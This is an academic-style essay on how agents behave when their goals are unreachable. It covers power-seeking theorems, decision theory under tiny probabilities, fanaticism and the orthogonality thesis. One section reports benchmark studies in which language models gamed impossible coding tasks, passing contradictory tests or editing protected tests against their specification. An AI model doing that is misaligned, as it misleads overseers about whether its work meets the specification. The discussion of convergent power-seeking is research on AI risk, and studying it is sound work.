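Two of the four positions favour entering the room and only one favours switching off, as the theorem predicts. This count still holds if the agent's actual reward is in the unreachable state, but that agent has no reason to stay on. The theorem is about the whole set of rearranged goals, and an agent acts on only one of them.

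Thorstad makes a similar objection to using such theorems for prediction. He calls rearrangements of an agent's values "motivationally inert", because the agent maximises only the values it actually has. One could reply that the agent might easily have ended up with any of the rearranged values, and so is lucky if its own are harmless. Thorstad answers that this depends on how agents acquire their values. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference, even though it is a rearrangement of his own. The appeal to luck seems stronger for an agent trained carelessly than for one whose designers reliably give it the values they intend.

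His other objection is to the counting of outcomes. He replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely between these states but can never leave, and all it does there is something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. If we accept this, we have an easy way to keep dangerous agents harmless. But extra options matter to an agent only if it values some of them differently, so if a sophisticated agent would regard all the states of Dreamland as much the same, we can't rely on counting states in the original problem either.

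### Random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, called Sia, if we knew nothing about what she wants. Her utility function, D, assigns a number to each possible world according to how well it satisfies her desires. Gallow chooses these numbers at random, independently of one another, from distributions that are symmetric about the same average.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more acts to choose from, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if her desires follow a normal distribution. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. An act certain to lead to one world scores 1, and an act equally likely to lead to any of four worlds scores 0.5. Our estimate of how much Sia will like the certain act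 is twice as spread out as our estimate for the four-world act, because liking and disliking don't average out over several worlds. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow also finds that, when Sia faces a sequence of choices, she is more likely to make choices that give her more choices later. In many simple cases, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or better reasoning. The tendency towards further choices can even lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are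 random, she will probably play at least once, because most possible sequences of choices begin that way.

Gallow's model includes every world that might be actual "for all Sia is in a position to know". Some of these worlds may be ones she couldn't bring about. Suppose that she wants to send a message to a galaxy and isn't in a position to know that it lies beyond the horizon. The message then arrives in some of the model's worlds, and building a transmitter may have the highest expected utility. If so, the model correctly implies that building one is rational, but it doesn't follow that she can succeed.

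If Sia's desires distinguished only between worlds that had zero probability whatever she did, all her acts would be equally rational. Gallow's method of choosing desires makes this almost impossible. The numbers representing her desires come from continuous ranges, so the probability that two of them are exactly equal is zero. A randomly chosen Sia will almost certainly care about some difference that her choices can make. This follows from how the model generates desires, and it gives us no reason to think that intelligent agents in general have reachable goals.

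### Power over outcomes

Tarsney works with decision trees, which show the choices an agent may face, the chance events that may follow, and the outcomes at the end. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney also gives his agents random utility functions, on three conditions. The method of choosing them must not favour any outcome over another, it must not rule out any range of utility functions, and it must almost never choose one that assigns every outcome the same utility. He then proves results for several definitions of power, two of which matter most here:

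- One position offers more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others as well. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose it, but isn't certain to.
- One position offers more power than another in a stronger sense if it allows the agent to improve on every lottery in the other position in every direction, by moving a little probability from any outcome to any other. A random agent is then practically certain to choose it.

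Suppose that there are three outcomes. In one position, each has a probability of a third whatever the agent does. In a second, more powerful position, the agent can move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that cares only about the first outcome can raise its probability from 33% to 43%. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can make a similar improvement, so the stronger result has no exceptions among agents that have a preference. But an agent couldn't raise the probability of an outcome that was out of reach, so the stronger result assumes that the more powerful position gives the agent some chance of bringing about every outcome.

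The weaker result allows for unreachable outcomes. Suppose the third outcome has a probability of zero in both positions, and the more powerful position lets the agent choose freely between the other two. An agent that cares only about the third outcome is indifferent between the positions. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so this agent is equally likely to choose either position. A randomly selected agent is still more likely to choose the more powerful position, because many agents care about the difference between the first two outcomes.

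A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option a dead agent has, and usually many more. Tarsney takes this as partial support for the claim that survival is a convergent goal. Survival also gives more options to an agent whose goal is unreachable dead or alive, but none of them can achieve that goal.

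The list of outcomes might include only possible ones. In that case, an agent whose sole aim is to square the circle assigns them all the same utility. Tarsney excludes such utility functions because a system that has one has "in effect, no final goals". That condition is reasonable for his theorems, but it means that they can't be evidence that every agent has a realisable goal. Even what he calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, wouldn't help this agent, because squaring the circle isn't a possible outcome.

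Even when outcomes are reachable, the kind of power an agent wants can depend on its goal. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally probable, or raise the probability of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. If three outcomes are good and one is bad, the agent should rule out the bad one, which makes a good outcome certain rather than five-sixths likely. If only one outcome is good, the agent should raise its probability to a half, because ruling out a bad outcome would raise it only to a third. Tarsney's proof that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power is a general version of this example.

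Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival and resources partly because they make different assumptions about which outcomes are available. In Tarsney's examples, an agent that gains resources can still choose any outcome it could have had without them. In Gallow's model, a world in which the agent, Sia, has gained resources differs from any world in which she hasn't, and she may have desires about that difference, so her larger set of options doesn't include the smaller one. Tarsney accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities, so his two relations will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options.

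### From possible goals to actual agents

These results can't show what proportion of actual agents have unreachable goals, because they are based on counting possible goals or choosing them at random, whereas actual agents get their goals from evolution, upbringing or the people who design them. Thorstad discusses this limitation in a 2024 working paper. He argues that we want to know what is likely to happen given the decisions designers will make, and that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

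Thorstad has other objections to using these theorems as evidence that artificial agents will disempower humanity. One is that the theorems often establish less than the prediction requires, such as a tendency to keep options open or avoid being switched off, which an agent could have without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. He also thinks the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to moral reasons against doing so. Tarsney defends a more limited claim about power, but he thinks a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The disagreement is largely about how designers will shape the goals of such agents, which none of the theorems describes.

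People who build an agent for a purpose usually choose a goal they think it can achieve, because they want the result. Realisable goals may therefore be much more common among designed agents than among random programs. If so, the designers' choices would explain this, and designers could still give an agent an impossible goal by mistake.

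## What an agent does when its goal cannot be reached

Suppose designers mistakenly give an agent only one final goal, the existence of a machine that does useful work forever without a supply of energy. The agent's utility is 1 if such a machine ever exists and 0 otherwise. The laws of thermodynamics make the machine impossible, so the agent will fail whatever it does. How it behaves depends on whether it is completely certain that it will fail.

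### When every policy ties

With a utility function like this, the expected utility of a policy is the probability that the policy succeeds. If the agent assigns zero probability to success under every policy, every policy has an expected utility of zero. All policies are therefore equally optimal, including building a laboratory, growing apples, switching itself off and conquering the world.

Expected utility theory doesn't favour giving up and sitting still over the other tied policies. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know how it breaks ties, and its utility function doesn't specify that.

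Tarsney's indifferent agents choose at random, but the results depend on what they choose between. If an agent picks each small movement at random, it will twitch harmlessly, because hardly any random sequence of movements amounts to building a laboratory. If it picks at random from a short list of ambitious plans, it may carry out one of them very competently. An agent that breaks ties by saving effort will do nothing. One that breaks ties by changing the world as little as possible has in effect a second final goal, which determines what it does whenever the first leaves a tie. It might even gather resources to stop other people from changing things.

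Estimation errors can also break a tie between plans that have no chance of success. A real agent would have to estimate each plan's chance, and it might arrive at a tiny positive number when the true chance is zero. If it always follows the plan with the highest estimate, a rounding error will be enough to make it pursue one wholeheartedly.

The policies tie because they all have the same chance of success, and they would tie even if that chance were above zero. An agent that wants yesterday's coin toss to have landed heads may think it has a 0.5 chance of success. But nothing it does now can change that chance, so its goal gives it no more guidance than the impossible machine does.

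### When the agent is not quite certain

Now suppose that the agent has some credence e, greater than zero, that its goal is reachable. Perhaps the laws of thermodynamics have an exception that nobody has found. Let s(π) be the probability that policy π succeeds if the goal is reachable. If the goal is unreachable, π has no chance, so

EU(π) = e × s(π) + (1 − e) × 0 = e × s(π).

The agent's choice of policy can't change e, because whether a goal is reachable depends on the laws of physics and the agent's present situation. Every policy's expected utility is therefore s(π) multiplied by the same positive number, so the ranking of policies does not depend on e.

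For example, suppose that if the machine is possible, the agent would succeed with a probability of 0.6 by acquiring resources first and 0.2 by starting work at once:

| Credence that the goal is reachable | Value of acquiring resources first | Value of acting at once | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Acquires resources |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Acquires resources |
| One in a million | 6 in ten million | 2 in ten million | Acquires resources |
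| 0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on how it breaks ties |

If two policies lead to the same result in some situation, an agent can ignore that situation when choosing between them. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. An agent that thinks its goal is almost certainly unreachable therefore behaves exactly like one that is sure it can succeed. It plans for the unlikely case in which its choices make a difference, just as an agent that wanted to send souls to heaven would plan for the case in which souls exist.

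This extends the argument for convergent means to many unreachable goals. If resources would help an agent that could reach its goal, they also look worth having to an agent that can't reach it but isn't certain of that. The same exceptions apply. If gathering resources would lower the chance of success even when the goal is reachable, as it would for Gallow's milk delivery, the agent will act at once, however small its credence that the goal is reachable.

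The agent's choice depends on how e is divided among the possibilities, not on its size. Suppose the agent has a credence of 3 in ten million that thermodynamics fails in extremely cold matter, and 7 in ten million that it fails near black holes. A cold laboratory would succeed with a probability of 0.8 if the failure is in cold matter, and an expedition to a black hole would succeed with a probability of 0.5 if it is near black holes. The laboratory's overall chance of success is then 2.4 in ten million and the expedition's is 3.5 in ten million, so the agent should go on the expedition. If new evidence halved both credences, the expedition would still be better. If it halved only the credence about black holes, the expedition's chance would fall to 1.75 in ten million and the agent should build the laboratory.

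The agent therefore has a reason to find out where an exception to thermodynamics is most likely to be, but not whether one exists. Suppose a perfectly reliable test could settle whether the machine is possible. If it is possible, the agent will acquire resources, as it would have done without the test. If it is impossible, all the agent's policies tie, so it has lost nothing by acquiring resources. The test is worth nothing to the agent, unlike the weather forecast, which was worth 2 to the walker with the umbrella. The agent would refuse the test if it used up any resources that might help to build the machine.

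### Adding an ordinary goal

Most agents want more than one thing. Suppose the agent also wants apples, and that a tonne of apples adds as much to its utility as the machine would. Its credence that the machine is possible is still one in a million.

Acquiring resources first is 4 in ten million better for the machine than acting at once, so the agent will give up at most 4 ten-millionths of a tonne of apples, or 0.4 grams, to acquire them first. If the alternative is to ignore the machine altogether, it will give up at most 0.6 grams. A whole apple usually weighs more than a hundred grams, so the agent wouldn't sacrifice even one for the machine.

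The size of e now matters a great deal. If the agent's credence were 0.5, acquiring resources first would be better by 0.2, and the agent would give up as much as 200 kilograms of apples to do so. Testing whether the machine is possible also has some value to an agent with a credence of one in a million. Suppose this agent would have to give up 100 kilograms of apples to pursue the machine by the best policy. It won't pursue the machine without the test. If the test showed that the machine was possible, pursuing it would bring a net gain worth half a tonne of apples. The test has a one in a million chance of showing this, so it is worth half a gram of apples.

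An unreachable goal can therefore determine what an agent does if it has no other goal, but will have little effect if the agent also has an ordinary one. However, if two ways of running the orchard yield equally many apples, the agent will choose the one that is better for the machine. If it wants only ten tonnes of apples, it may work on the machine once it has them. It might instead use its surplus to guard the apples, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, but only while guarding them raises its expected utility more than working on the machine would.

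How much the agent values each goal also matters. If it valued the machine as much as a million tonnes of apples, it would give up as much as 600 kilograms of apples for its tiny chance of success. A sufficiently valuable goal could outweigh almost anything else, even if the agent were nearly certain that the goal was unreachable.

### Whether a credence should ever be zero

An agent with only one goal has a definite plan if it thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the goal can be reached, but it has no plan if it thinks there is no chance at all. It therefore matters whether a good reasoner would ever be completely certain that its goal is unreachable.

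There is a standard reason to avoid a credence of zero in anything that evidence could support. When an agent gets new evidence, Bayes' theorem gives its new credence in a claim:

new credence = old credence × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence)

If an agent's credence in a claim is zero, updating on evidence leaves it at zero. An agent that started with no credence in perpetual motion would still have none after watching such a machine run for a thousand years. It would have to attribute everything it saw to fraud or faulty instruments.

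Our confidence in the laws of physics comes from evidence, so a good reasoner should allow some chance that they are false. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of *In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, describes a charity whose supporters admit that its project is "probably physically impossible". The project can still have a very high expected value if success would be valuable enough.

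Contradictions are different, because the rules of probability give them a probability of zero. An ideal reasoner that saw every logical consequence of what it knew would be certain that nobody could square the circle. If that were its only goal, all its policies would rank equally. Real reasoners don't see every consequence, so someone who has read the proof that the task is impossible might still allow a one in a billion chance that the proof contains a mistake. She could plan for that case by searching for the mistake or paying other mathematicians to help her. For a reasoner like this, a contradiction that is hard to see works much like a conflict with physics.

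The goal of having a number of apples that is both even and odd is harder to plan for. Perhaps nobody should be absolutely certain of anything, even that this goal is impossible. But to rank its policies, an agent would need to judge which would work best if the goal were reachable, and it is hard to see why buying apples would work better than selling them. If every policy has the same chance of success in that case, the policies still tie even though e is greater than zero.

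An agent can also have a credence of zero in achieving a goal that is possible. Computers commonly store numbers in a format that can't represent positive values smaller than about 5 × 10^−324, so a machine that calculated a smaller probability would round it to zero. Zero probabilities also occur without rounding. If a dart is equally likely to land on every part of a board, its probability of hitting any exact mathematical point is zero, even though it must land somewhere. If every possible throw had zero probability of hitting a particular point, an agent that wanted only to hit that point would face a tie between its options, even though its goal was realisable.

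### Whether to act on tiny probabilities

Someone might object that a very intelligent agent wouldn't spend its whole existence on a chance of less than one in a million, because doing so would be irrational. Philosophers have discussed similar worries under the name "Pascal's mugging", a term Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007, according to *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to repay him the next day with much more. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres is perhaps one in a thousand, so the offer is worth only a tenth of a livre. The same chance of 20,000 livres would be worth 20, but Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep that promise. The mugger then points out that Pascal's utility function adds up happy days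 of life. Pascal eventually hands over his wallet for what Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, calls an extremely tiny chance of an extremely large reward.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that Pascal's credence in the promise should keep falling as the promised reward grows. This protects him only if his credence falls quickly enough. If the mugger doubles his offer and Pascal's credence falls by a third, the offer becomes more attractive. Some versions of the problem don't depend on an incredible promise. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

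Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any guaranteed amount of value, some tiny chance of an enormous amount is better. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also includes in the view the claim that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is even worse. An online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics research that has some chance of bringing astronomically many blissful lives into existence. A fanatic would fund the research if the number of lives were large enough.

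A fanatic gives up something good and certain for a tiny chance of something better. An agent that wants only the impossible machine isn't fanatical in this sense, because it has nothing else to give up. It is choosing between a 6 in ten million chance and a 2 in ten million chance of the same outcome. Someone who thinks the donor should prevent the death from malaria can consistently say the agent should take the larger chance.

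A critic might answer that rational agents ignore very small probabilities. If the agent treated every probability below one in 100,000 as zero, its policies would tie again. But this rule can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose someone offers the agent 100,000 free lottery tickets, each with an independent one in 200,000 chance of winning. An agent that ignores each ticket's chance has no reason to accept any, although together they have about a 39% chance of including a winner. Judging whole policies instead of single acts would avoid this mistake, but it would still seem strange to be indifferent between a larger and a smaller chance of the same prize when both are free. A more plausible rule would use tiny probabilities only to break ties, and an agent that followed it would still acquire resources for its machine.

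The objection has more force against an agent with other goals. Such an agent could be fanatical, but only if the unreachable goal were valuable enough to make up for its tiny chance of success. When the machine was worth a tonne of apples, the agent would give up less than a gram of apples for it. Suppose instead that the agent wanted as much free energy as possible and placed no upper limit on its value. If it saw a one in a million chance of an exception to thermodynamics that would supply energy worth a trillion tonnes of apples, it could give up as many as 600,000 tonnes to pursue it.

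Putting an upper limit on utility would prevent this, but it has a drawback, which an example in *Tiny probabilities of great value* helps to show. In the example, a woman can repeatedly make her happy life ten times longer, but each time her probability of getting it falls by 0.1% of its current value, and if she doesn't get it she dies at once. Each trade looks excellent on its own. After ten trades she has a 99% chance of ten billion years, but after 50,000 she has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life.

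Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unpleasant implications in cases like this. If the theory implies that she should make every trade and that the last position is better than the first, it is reckless, because she should then swap a very good prospect for almost certain death. If it implies that she may stop somewhere, it is timid, because she may then turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If it implies that each trade is an improvement but the last position is not better than the first, "better than" is no longer transitive, and an agent guided by it might trade in circles.

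An agent whose utility has an upper limit is timid. As the lives get longer, they approach the limit, and eventually another tenfold increase adds too little to justify a slightly greater risk of death. Many people would accept that result for the sake of avoiding recklessness. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it:

- It requires turning down trade-offs that seem clearly attractive.
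- It requires either ranking pairs of gambles inconsistently when they have the same structure, or being absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.
- It makes the ranking of our options depend on remote events that we can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.
- It often means failing to rank options in the way we already know we would rank them if we learned more.

These drawbacks are a reason to doubt that fanatical behaviour would show a failure of intelligence. They don't show that every intelligent agent would be fanatical, because an excellent planner could have a utility function with an upper limit. In Russell's 2022 dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, which is important when the estimates are so small. An agent that isn't sure whether its credence is one in a million or one in ten million can't tell whether the machine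 is worth 0.6 grams of apples or 0.06, but this uncertainty doesn't change its plan if the machine is all it wants.

### Language models with impossible tasks

Experiments with language models provide some related evidence, although the models' goals are much less clear than those in the examples above. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models programming tasks, each with a specification of what the code should do and a set of tests to check it. They altered the tests so that no correct program could pass them all. In "one-off" tasks they changed one expected answer, for example by requiring a program that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. In "conflicting" tasks they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification over the tests, so any pass meant that a model had broken its instructions. They call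 the proportion of passes the cheating rate.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on real software projects and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on shorter, self-contained problems. The figures for the software projects are approximate because some of the altered tests were faulty in unintended ways. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the same tasks, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason.

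Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On the conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when stricter instructions told the model to stop and explain any flawed tests. On the conflicting software tasks, the rate fell from 54% to 9% when the model could end the task by asking for human help. This option lowered the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

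Newer models still differ widely. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks of their own, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model attempted each task six times, with different amounts of pressure and with or without a warning that a person would check its work:

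| Model | Cheating episodes out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 |

Ozer and Nti had registered their plan for five of the models in advance, and later added Kimi and Gemini as an exploratory extension.

Results from one set of tasks don't necessarily carry over to another. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the shorter problems from *ImpossibleBench*. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports no forbidden edits by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven of the conflicting software tasks when the instructions did not encourage such edits. That result is based on 46 attempts, and Zhang counted only edits to the protected tests.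 Ozer and Nti also found no such edits by GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also counted programs that broke the specification to satisfy the contradictory test.

An agent given an impossible task may still have an achievable final goal. An employee whose manager asks her to square the circle can explain that nobody can do it and still get paid. She wanted to do her job well, and squaring the circle was at most a means to that. Likewise, what someone asks a language model to do may differ from what it values for its own sake, if it values anything. In these experiments, a model could satisfy the specification or pass the tests, but not both, and it could always report the conflict.

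Ozer and Nti tested how much this mattered by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification took priority and that the models should leave the contradictory test failing and explain why. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. The tasks were still impossible, but the instructions now specified an achievable result to aim for.

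If an agent's only final goal was a program that met the specification and passed every test, no achievable result would have satisfied it. If it was certain of the contradiction, it would have valued cheating, reporting the conflict and deleting all its work equally, at zero. The models seem to have understood the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and another model, Grok 4.7, reviewed the reasoning in the cheating episodes for Ozer and Nti, and in 97% of them both found that the model had recognised the conflict. Some of those episodes were GPT-5.6 Sol's own, but the figure for the other four models that cheated was 363 out of 364. Yet Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time under the original instructions, and the two Claude models never did. Such consistent choices suggest that each model treated some achievable results as better than others, as an agent with a second goal would.

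## Whether an intelligent agent can have an impossible goal

The perpetual motion machine example depends on the assumption that a capable agent can have a goal that is impossible to achieve. The orthogonality thesis seems to allow this, but most arguments for it are about agents that succeed, and it isn't obvious that these arguments apply to an agent that can't. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can aim at something she believes is impossible or can only wish for it.

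### Which goals the thesis leaves out

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, so his version leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use.

These restrictions still allow most impossible goals. "Square the circle with ruler and compass" is short, easy to remember and has nothing to do with intelligence. In a footnote, Armstrong accepts the goal of disproving modus ponens and adds that the agent would soon see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

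### What a critic of the thesis must accept

Armstrong's main theoretical argument is a reductio, which supports a claim by showing that its denial has absurd consequences. Suppose a critic denies that any highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal, G. Armstrong lists seven claims that the critic would have to accept, and he finds all of them extraordinarily strong. They look less extraordinary if G is impossible:

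| What the critic must accept | If G is squaring the circle |
|---|---|
| No efficient algorithm that could exist in our world has G as its goal | Depends on what "efficient" means |
| A being that wanted G and had unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to design such an algorithm | Depends on what "efficient" means |
| A highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design one | Depends on what "efficient" means |
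| A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G | True |
| No society of aliens could achieve G | True |
| No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G | Plausible, if only success earns a reward |
| No evolutionary pressure could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G | Plausible, if only success helps the agent to survive |

Armstrong uses "efficient" and "intelligent" interchangeably. If an efficient agent is one that achieves its own goal, then no efficient agent has an impossible goal, and the first three claims are trivially true. If "efficient" instead means good at achieving goals in general, the critic still has to prove that an efficient agent can't have an impossible goal.

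In an earlier draft, Armstrong says we can assume the thesis until someone names a goal and gives strong arguments that it meets these conditions. Squaring the circle meets the two conditions about what societies can achieve, and the argument for this is a mathematical proof.

The reductio treats the society as an algorithm. If the society could achieve G, it would itself be an efficient algorithm with goal G, and the thesis would be true of G. The society can't achieve an impossible goal, so the argument doesn't support the thesis in that case. It doesn't refute the thesis either, because an agent might pursue a goal it can't achieve.

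We could repair the argument by replacing "achieve" with "pursue". A rich society that wanted to square the circle could pay mathematicians, compare their failed constructions and train their successors. Anyone who denied this would be making a strange claim about human nature, as Armstrong intended. The repaired argument is good evidence that intelligent agents can pursue an impossible goal while they think it might be possible. It's less clear what the society would do once everyone understood the proof that the task is impossible.

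### Building an agent with an impossible goal

Some of Armstrong's other arguments also depend on the goal being achievable. In one, he imagines a super-agent with unlimited computing power that designs an agent to achieve G in our world. The most effective design is presumably a very intelligent one if G is possible, but if G is impossible, every design is equally ineffective and the super-agent has no reason to choose an intelligent one.

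He also suggests building a single AI from two parts. One part's main goal is to survive, and the other threatens to erase it if it makes no progress towards G. A person with a gun to her head may likewise put great effort into a task she cares nothing about. But if G is impossible and can't be partly achieved, the first part can't make any progress, so the threat gives it no reason to behave one way rather than another. The designers could make the threat depend on something achievable, such as producing new attempts at a construction, but then they would have built an agent that produces attempts.

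Two of Armstrong's arguments don't depend on the agent achieving its goal. The simpler one applies when designers write an agent's utility function directly into its program. The designers could replace that function with any other, including one that gives 1 to outcomes in which someone has squared the circle and 0 to all others. The rest of the program would be as good at planning as before.

The other argument uses what Armstrong calls an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The second AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and chooses the one that best serves G. Armstrong counts the combined system as a superintelligent AI with goal G. If G is squaring the circle, the Oracle will report that no action achieves it. The system will then know that its goal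 is impossible, and what it does will depend on how it breaks ties.

Armstrong's informal test for having a goal is whether the agent brings about much the same result wherever it starts. For example, an agent that makes ice cream whatever its circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. No agent ever squares the circle, so the test implies that no agent has the goal of squaring it, which conflicts with his footnote about modus ponens.

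We could resolve the conflict by looking at how the agent responds to evidence. Suppose an agent builds a cold laboratory when it reads that the laws of thermodynamics may fail in very cold matter, then sets off for a black hole when it reads that they are more likely to fail there. The best explanation may be that it wants a perpetual motion machine, even though it will never have one.

This test doesn't help with agents that are certain they will fail. Suppose one agent wants only to square the circle, another wants only a perpetual motion machine, and each gives its goal a probability of zero. If both break ties by doing nothing, they will behave identically in every situation, and no evidence will change that. They differ only in how their designers built them. Someone who thinks having a goal is just a tendency to behave in certain ways should say that neither agent has a goal, while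 someone who thinks a goal is part of an agent's internal design can say that they have different goals.

Armstrong uses "incompleteness" for the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by people could have. Someone who thinks superintelligent agents can't have impossible goals accepts a version of this claim. Armstrong admits that his arguments against incompleteness are weaker than his arguments against the claim that all such agents would end up with one of a few goals.

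### Agents as tractable as their goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, in Arbital, has a limit that Armstrong's doesn't. The entry begins with the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue any kind of goal, but its more careful statement is that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals". This statement has two forms:

- The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it effectively.
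- The strong form adds that this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective. The only difficulty in its thinking is the difficulty of working out which policies serve the goal.

The entry illustrates this with the example of aliens who pay us to make paperclips. We could easily plan the work, and we wouldn't forget to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same factual questions about how to make them, so it should be able to plan at least as well as we would for money. The strong form would be false if, for example, the agent had to be bad at thinking about itself to avoid noticing that paperclips were pointless and losing interest. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need this defect, so it could be more intelligent than an agent that wanted them for their own sake.

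Supporters and critics also disagree about how much efficiency an agent can lose before the thesis counts as false. In the discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had a stricter standard in mind, which is that the loss must shrink towards zero as the agent becomes more sophisticated. He suggests that agents with complex goals may always have to do slightly more work than agents with simple ones.

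If the aliens offered to pay us for squaring the circle, we could never earn the money, because the task is impossible. According to the thesis, an agent that wanted to square the circle for its own sake could do at least as well as we could. This is true simply because we would achieve nothing. The thesis is therefore trivially true of impossible goals, and it doesn't tell us whether an intelligent agent could have one.

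The test is more informative if we ask whether we could plan for the goal instead of whether we would achieve it. Suppose the aliens offered us a galaxy for building a perpetual motion machine. We would almost certainly fail, but we could still plan sensibly, for example by asking where physicists have tested thermodynamics least thoroughly. An agent that wanted the machine for its own sake could make the same plans. If the aliens instead wanted a number of apples that was both even and odd, we wouldn't know where to start, however large the reward.

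A sceptical commenter on the Arbital entry objects that tractability measures how hard a goal is to accomplish, not how hard it is to hold. This is a good objection to anyone who infers that no intelligent agent could have an intractable goal, because a person can easily want a hash to be zero without any idea how to make that happen.

The same commenter worries that the thesis might become true by definition. Its supporters exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they also excluded every other goal that turned out to be incompatible with great intelligence, no counterexample would be possible. One reply is that the practical arguments about AI safety based on the thesis don't need agents with circular preferences, and need only the possibility of both a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser. These arguments don't need agents with impossible goals either,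 so the thesis can support them whether or not it covers such goals.

### Two ways to measure intelligence

Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. Armstrong asks whether an agent can effectively achieve "its goals in general situations", which suggests we should judge each agent by its own goals. But he defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average person, which requires many different goals.

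Judging an agent's intelligence only by its success at its own goals has odd results. An agent with an impossible goal would score zero, so by definition no intelligent agent could have one. A brilliant chess player would stop counting as intelligent when she gave up chess to try to square the circle, even if she could still win every game. An agent whose only goal was for at least one atom to exist would get a perfect score without doing anything.

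We could instead compare each agent's result with the best result that any agent could achieve for the same goal. This is fairer to agents with difficult goals, but if the best possible result is zero, every agent matches it. For example, an agent that did nothing would count as being as intelligent as a great mathematician if both had the goal of squaring the circle.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) avoid these results by testing every agent on the same enormous range of tasks. In their model, an agent acts in an environment that sends it observations and rewards, and its total reward is never more than 1. The intelligence of an agent with policy π is

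Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum includes every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. For example, suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.9 in an environment with a 3-bit program and 0.4 in one with a 5-bit program. These two contribute 0.9/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.125 to its score. Nobody could calculate the full score, because no program can find K for every environment.

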